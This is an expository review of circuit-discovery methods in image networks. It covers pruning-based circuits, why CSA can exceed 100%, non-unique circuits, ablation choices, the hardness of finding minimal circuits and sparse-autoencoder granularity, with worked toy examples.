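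Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extracted the circuits by ranking the weights by activation times gradient on photographs of the category, much as in ActGrad, and removing the lowest-ranked first. They needed at least four photographs per category for a stable ranking. The circle detector's subcircuits each came from a single drawing, which is a further reason for caution about them. Pruning can shift all of a unit's activations up or down, so at each level they also refitted the constant added to the output unit to maximize CSA.

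Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle found that a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the unpruned score. Andrade and Konkle report much larger circuits, with an average sparsity of 45.3%. Whether that is the share of weights removed or kept, the circuits contain about half the network, roughly ten times the 5% in the other study. These larger circuits scored 47.5% on new photographs, which is 90.9% of the complete network's 52.3%. Keeping somewhat more of the original performance may account for part of the difference in size, but probably not for a factor of ten.

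The overlap between the circuits of two categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%. Two circuits can share nearly all their connections and differ only in the last layer, because each output unit has only 4,096 connections of its own, out of about 61 million in the network.

### Scores above 100%

CSA rose at first as Andrade and colleagues removed connections, peaking at a median of 188% of the unpruned score with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. They suggest that the complete network must use inhibition to manage competition between interfering pathways, and that pruning removes much of this inhibition.

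Invented activations for two similar categories, tabby and tiger cat, show what this could do:

| | Tabby photograph | Tiger cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation of the tabby unit | 8 | 6 |
| Inhibition of the tabby unit | −5 | −5 |
| Tabby unit, complete | 3 | 1 |
| Tabby unit, without inhibition | 8 | 6 |
| Tiger cat unit | 4 | 5 |

The complete network classifies the tiger cat correctly but gets the tabby wrong, because 3 is less than 4. The circuit, which lacks the inhibition, classifies the tabby correctly but produces a false alarm on the tiger cat.

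With 20 photographs per category, correctly identifying one more tabby adds 5 percentage points to CSA, while a false alarm on one of the 19,980 photographs in other categories subtracts only about 0.005 points. A circuit could therefore cause hundreds of false alarms for each extra tabby and still improve its score.

Refitting the constant could have the same effect without any pruning, since a larger constant makes the unit have the highest output more often. The complete network's average of 52.3% is close to AlexNet's ordinary accuracy, which suggests that its constants were the original ones. At 188% of that average, a unit would score about 98%. If the peak of 188% comes from the same procedure, some of the gain may be unrelated to inhibition. Refitting the complete unit's constant too would show how much of the gain comes from refitting.

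The scoring may also favour removing inhibitory weights. Hamblin and colleagues took the absolute values of their scores, but Andrade and Konkle do not mention doing so. If the scores keep their signs, inhibitory weights score lowest and are pruned first. The 2026 follow-up on AlexNet's output units uses "excitation-inhibition balanced pruning", according to its title, so the group seems to have returned to this problem.

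Whatever the cause, a circuit that does much better than the network isn't a faithful copy, because a faithful copy would also make the network's mistakes. Lost inhibition can also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a polysemantic unit splits. If a terrier subcircuit omits a connection that inhibits the unit on cylinders, its response to cylinders rises, and the error measure used for conv5:9 can't distinguish that rise from a drop. Researchers can report the activations themselves and check whether the circuit and the network agree on each image, including those the network gets wrong.

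### More than one circuit for the same response

Even a circuit that agrees with the network on every input may not be the only one that does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six components and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1. It uses the exclusive-or operation, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1:

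$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The output is the exclusive-or of all six. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the output is always $x_2$. The component $v_1$ produces this by itself, but $v_2$ and $v_4$ together also produce it, because $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$. Five circuits reproduce the output without any unnecessary components. One is $v_1$ alone, and the other four each pair $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ shares no component with the other four.

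An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Here, more than one explanation fits, even though the evidence covers every possible input.

This makes low overlap weaker evidence for a split. If a search on terriers returned $v_1$ and a search on cylinders returned $v_2$ and $v_4$, the overlap would be 0 even though both circuits do the same thing. Testing each subcircuit on the other category, as the conv5:9 experiment did, would expose the mistake, because each would reproduce both responses.

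However, the test on the other category can also depend on which circuit the search returns. Suppose a unit has three connections with these contributions:

| Connection | Terrier | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Complete unit | 5 | 5 |

Connection 1 alone reproduces the terrier response and loses the cylinder response, so the unit appears to split. Connection 2 alone fits terriers just as well but keeps the cylinder response. All three connections have the same ActGrad score on the terrier, so the score doesn't favor either result. A single search can find too many splits or too few, but if researchers try several searches and report the one that separates the categories best, they will find too many.

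Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define a "necessary circuit" as the units that every minimal circuit for a behaviour contains. A comparison of the necessary circuits for terriers and for cylinders would not depend on which circuit a search found. In the example with six components, though, no component is necessary, since $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are each enough on their own.

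A more practical remedy is to extract circuits with several methods and report how many of them separate the categories. Anand and colleagues came close to this with unit 255, whose responses to dogs and stripes separated under three gradient-based scores and under learned masks. The random-split control for conv5:9 shows only that ActGrad returns nearly the same circuit from different photographs, and a stable method could still return the same one of several possible circuits each time.

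### What replaces the removed connections

Hamblin and colleagues replaced the output of every removed kernel with zero. This is one kind of ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation. Other kinds replace the output with its average over a set of inputs, or with its value on a different input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices matter.

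The main case Miller and colleagues study is a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Faithfulness compares how much higher the circuit scores "Mary" than "John" with how much higher the complete model does. Those researchers had reported 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation, some versions of it gave results above 100% and others gave results below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

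Ordinary experimental choices produced both extremes. The experiments differed in whether they removed connections between components or whole components, used values from another sentence or averages, and ablated at every word or only at the positions the circuit specifies. The version that removes connections only at the specified positions best matches what the discoverers claimed about the circuit, and its median was well over 100%.

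The result also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the complete model scores the right name higher than the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 2 and by 3. Averaging first gives $2.5/2.5$, or 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 300%, which average to 175%. The first method makes the circuit look perfect although it doesn't match the model on either sentence. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

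They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines what the circuit is supposed to do. They tested this on small transformers compiled from programs, whose algorithms are therefore known. One of them calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x, which requires each character's position. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so ablating with values from another input preserves them, and the circuit can omit the connection that carries them. Ablating with zeros erases them, so the circuit must include that connection. Three automatic search methods had earlier failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly when the search used the same ablation as the definition of the correct circuit.

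The same choice can decide whether a unit splits. Let $t$ be a signal for terriers, $c$ a signal for cylinders and $k$ a signal that is always 4, and suppose the unit computes

$$\max(0,\ t + c + k - 4).$$

A terrier gives $t = 6$ and $c = 0$, and a cylinder gives $t = 0$ and $c = 6$, so the unit's activation is 6 for both. The table shows, for each of three kinds of ablation, the smallest subcircuit that still gives 6 on a terrier and 0 on a photograph with neither object.

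| Removed signals become | Terrier subcircuit keeps | Its response to a cylinder | Overlap with cylinder subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $t$ and $k$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average over many varied photographs | $t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Average over equal numbers of terriers and cylinders | $t$ and $c$ | 6 | 1 |

In the second row, terriers and cylinders are so rare that the averages of $t$ and $c$ are close to 0. In the third row, the average of $c$ is 3, so removing $c$ would raise the terrier response from 6 to 9. The subcircuit therefore has to keep $c$ to register that no cylinder is present. Removing all three signals would bring the response back to 6, but the response would then be 6 on every photograph, including one with neither object. The unit splits completely in the first two rows and not at all in the third.

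Setting kernels to zero can also push activations in a network's later layers far outside their usual range. A subcircuit may then lose the other category's response because the computation has broken down, which would look like a split. But zeroing also forces both subcircuits to keep constant signals such as $k$, which raises their overlap and makes them look less separate. Repeating the conv5:9 experiment with averages from a broad set of photographs instead of zeros would show whether either effect was large.

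Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe the ablation procedure precisely and to decide which task the circuit should perform. They do not recommend one ablation for every purpose, but they advise testing a circuit made of connections by removing connections, and reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Hadad and colleagues go further and require a circuit to work under a continuous range of replacement values. They join the circuit and the complete network into one larger network, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They tested this on small image classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and aircraft taxiing. Of the circuits found by using zeros or averages as replacements, only 33–63% passed, depending on the network and the ablation. The circuits found by verification all passed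 by construction and were about the same size.

The verified search takes far more computation than the ordinary one. On the object classifier, it took about an hour and a half, compared with about a tenth of a second. Nobody can yet run it on a large model, though it may be feasible for a single filter in a small network.

A proof removes the doubt about untested values, but its result still depends on the range of values someone decides is relevant. If the range includes cylinder photographs, $c$ can be anything from 0 to 6 while the unit responds to a terrier. A terrier subcircuit without $c$ could then give 12 instead of 6, so it would fail, and the unit would count as unsplit. If the range covers only small changes to terrier photographs, $c$ stays near 0 and the unit splits.

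### Searching for the smallest circuit

The invented units are small enough that one can try every subset of their connections. Adolfi and colleagues asked how hard the search is in general. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. They prove that this problem and many variants are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Many of the problems are also hard to approximate, so no known algorithm can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest in a reasonable time.

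The proofs cover the worst case in simple layered networks. The problem might be easier in trained networks, because training may produce structure that a search can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about it to assume this, and that practical methods already tend to give conflicting or unfaithful circuits.

The difficulty mostly affects negative results about splitting. A search that stops too early leaves unnecessary kernels in the terrier subcircuit. If some of them carry the response to cylinders, the unit will seem not to split. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single computation. A successful split is much easier to check, because running the subcircuit on both sets of photographs shows whether it separates them.

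Adolfi and colleagues propose a more modest goal, a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which must contain at least one component whose removal breaks it but may also contain superfluous ones. One can find such a circuit by ordering the components and removing more and more of them. The circuit works when nothing is removed and fails when everything is, so at some point removing one more component breaks it. For the 12,864 kernels that feed conv3:56, repeatedly halving the search range would find such a point in about 14 tests.

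The search on conv5:9 was similar. Hamblin and colleagues removed kernels in order of score and compared the last subcircuits whose error stayed below 0.15. The next small group of kernels due for removal was therefore essential at that point, but kernels earlier in the ranking might not have been.

Testing every remaining kernel separately would be more thorough, but the search can still keep unnecessary kernels. In the example with six components, the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ works and removing any one component breaks it, even though $v_1$ alone also works. A similar problem arises in an image network if one kernel excites the unit and another cancels that excitation on terriers. Removing either kernel changes the response, so the search keeps both, although together they add nothing on terriers. If only the excitatory kernel responds to cylinders, the subcircuit will respond to them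 too.

Hadad and colleagues show that this cannot happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Ordinary pruning doesn't guarantee this property, because added components can inhibit or cancel out others. They prove that their verified circuits have the property when they are required to work over both a range of inputs and a range of replacement values. The proof assumes that the second range includes the first and that activations from the second range can be freely combined. Removing components one by one then leaves a circuit with no superfluous parts, though not necessarily the smallest possible circuit.

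They also estimate how small a circuit could be. If removing a set of components always breaks the response, every working circuit must contain at least one component from that set. Enough of these sets give a minimum circuit size, and in some experiments the circuit they had found was exactly that size.

This could make a negative verdict much stronger. Suppose one of the last kernels before the unit is essential for both terriers and cylinders. Under the condition that Hadad and colleagues describe, every subcircuit for either category must contain that kernel, so a longer search would not find one without it. Many such kernels would be real evidence of a shared computation.

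### How finely to divide a unit

Even with a perfect search for circuits, a researcher would still need to know how many parts to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models. A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of directions, whose size the researcher chooses. Some people had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features, each complete and impossible to divide further.

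Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned from GPT-2. The first had 49,152 directions. The second had only 2,304, so it had to describe each of the first autoencoder's directions as a combination of a few more general ones. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

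A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the correct original out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the parts are informative. But they account for only 55.47% of the variation in the original directions, and these general parts leave much of "Einstein" unexplained.

Another experiment moved directions from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some directions improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed something. Others mostly repeated what it already contained, sometimes by merging several of its directions. For example, a small autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, and a blue square then activates two of them. A larger autoencoder can have nine directions, one per combination, so that only one is active at a time. Training rewards having few active directions,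 so it can favour a single "blue square" direction over separate "blue" and "square" directions.

Conv5:9 presents a similar choice. One could divide its terriers by pose or coat colour, and each group might well have a slightly different subcircuit. If a method can keep dividing until something separates, nearly every unit will appear to split. The number of parts will then depend on the procedure, as it did when DUNE's settings changed. A method that favours few active parts may make the opposite mistake and merge two concepts that often occur together.

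The analogy is limited because Leask and colleagues divided directions in a layer's activations, not the connections that feed a unit, and studied only two language models. They are unsure whether natural units exist, and suggest either looking for them with other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Decomposing a network's weights may be one of the better alternatives, since the number of components in the VPD decomposition stayed nearly constant as the number available changed.

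The simplest precaution for a category-wise split is to choose the categories before extracting any circuits. It can be clear whether a unit separates terriers from cylinders even if it is unclear how many mechanisms the unit has.

### Weaker activations

Hamblin and colleagues chose the categories for conv5:9 from its 300 highest activations, which come from about one in 4,300 ImageNet training photographs. *PURE* used the top 100 images, as did O'Mahony and colleagues. These experiments may therefore miss much of what a unit does.

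Judging a unit by its top images can bias the verdict in both directions. If a unit responds most strongly to terriers and more weakly to cylinders, its top images may show only terriers, so it would look monosemantic and nobody would try to split it. When a unit does split, the split can look more complete than it is. Two subcircuits may reproduce the top 300 activations almost perfectly, yet the unit's responses to thousands of other photographs may depend on kernels that neither subcircuit contains.

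Newer extraction methods also rely on strong activations. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi take one photograph and look for several circuits, each for a different concept in it. They start from the neurons whose activation on this photograph is among the top 1% across all photographs. From each of these neurons, they work forward through the network and connect two neurons if two scores are both high enough.

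The first score measures dependence: they set the earlier neuron to zero and record how much the later neuron's activation falls. The second measures whether the two neurons respond to similar things. If $S_1$ is the set of images that most activate the earlier neuron and $S_2$ is the set for the later one, the score is

$$\frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1|}.$$

In a ResNet-50, a photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

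The second score penalizes polysemantic neurons. Suppose each set has 100 images, the earlier neuron detects only terriers, and the later one responds equally to terriers and cylinders. At most 50 images can be in both sets, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. If the later neuron responds equally to five concepts, the limit is 0.2. A strict threshold would exclude such a neuron from the circuit, however much it depended on the terrier detector. The method also keeps or drops whole neurons, so it does not divide a polysemantic neuron between its concepts.

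Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting the neurons in them to zero and measuring how much the network's output fell for 100 photographs. Across four convolutional networks, the output fell by an average of 8.6, from about 18.2. Removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it by 2.4. Removing neurons outside the circuits lowered it by 1.6, based on the scores for each network, although the paper reports an average of 1.74.

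The circuits contain neurons that matter for these photographs, partly because the method starts from neurons that are unusually active on them. A comparison with equally active neurons outside the circuits would be fairer. The test also doesn't show that each circuit is enough by itself, or that the division into sky, flags and clock is right. To test the division, one could remove the clock circuit and check whether the network stops responding to clocks but still responds to flags.

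In one example that comes closer to this, a ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Setting a circuit related to soccer balls to zero raised the output for the correct breed, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit related to the dog. The two circuits therefore had different effects, though the evidence comes from only one photograph.

In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the connections in the circuits appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those from an earlier method. This is evidence that people can make sense of the circuits, but people can't tell by looking at them whether the network computes the concepts separately. Kwon and colleagues warn that one concept may be spread over several circuits, particularly with strict thresholds. Counting circuits could therefore overstate the number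 of separate concepts in a network.

The paper justifies its focus on strong activations by citing earlier work, which found that highly active neurons carry much of the information about an image. This focus is reasonable for explaining the network's response to a particular photograph, but less suitable for deciding whether a unit has one function or several, because the unit's weaker responses are also part of what it does.

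A better test would sample photographs from the whole range of a unit's activations. DUNE partly does this by using roughly the top 16%. For conv5:9, one could run both subcircuits on photographs that activate the filter at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its maximum. If most of these responses remained in one subcircuit or the other, the split would describe the filter's behaviour in general, but if both subcircuits lost them, it would describe only the filter's response to the images that activate it most strongly.
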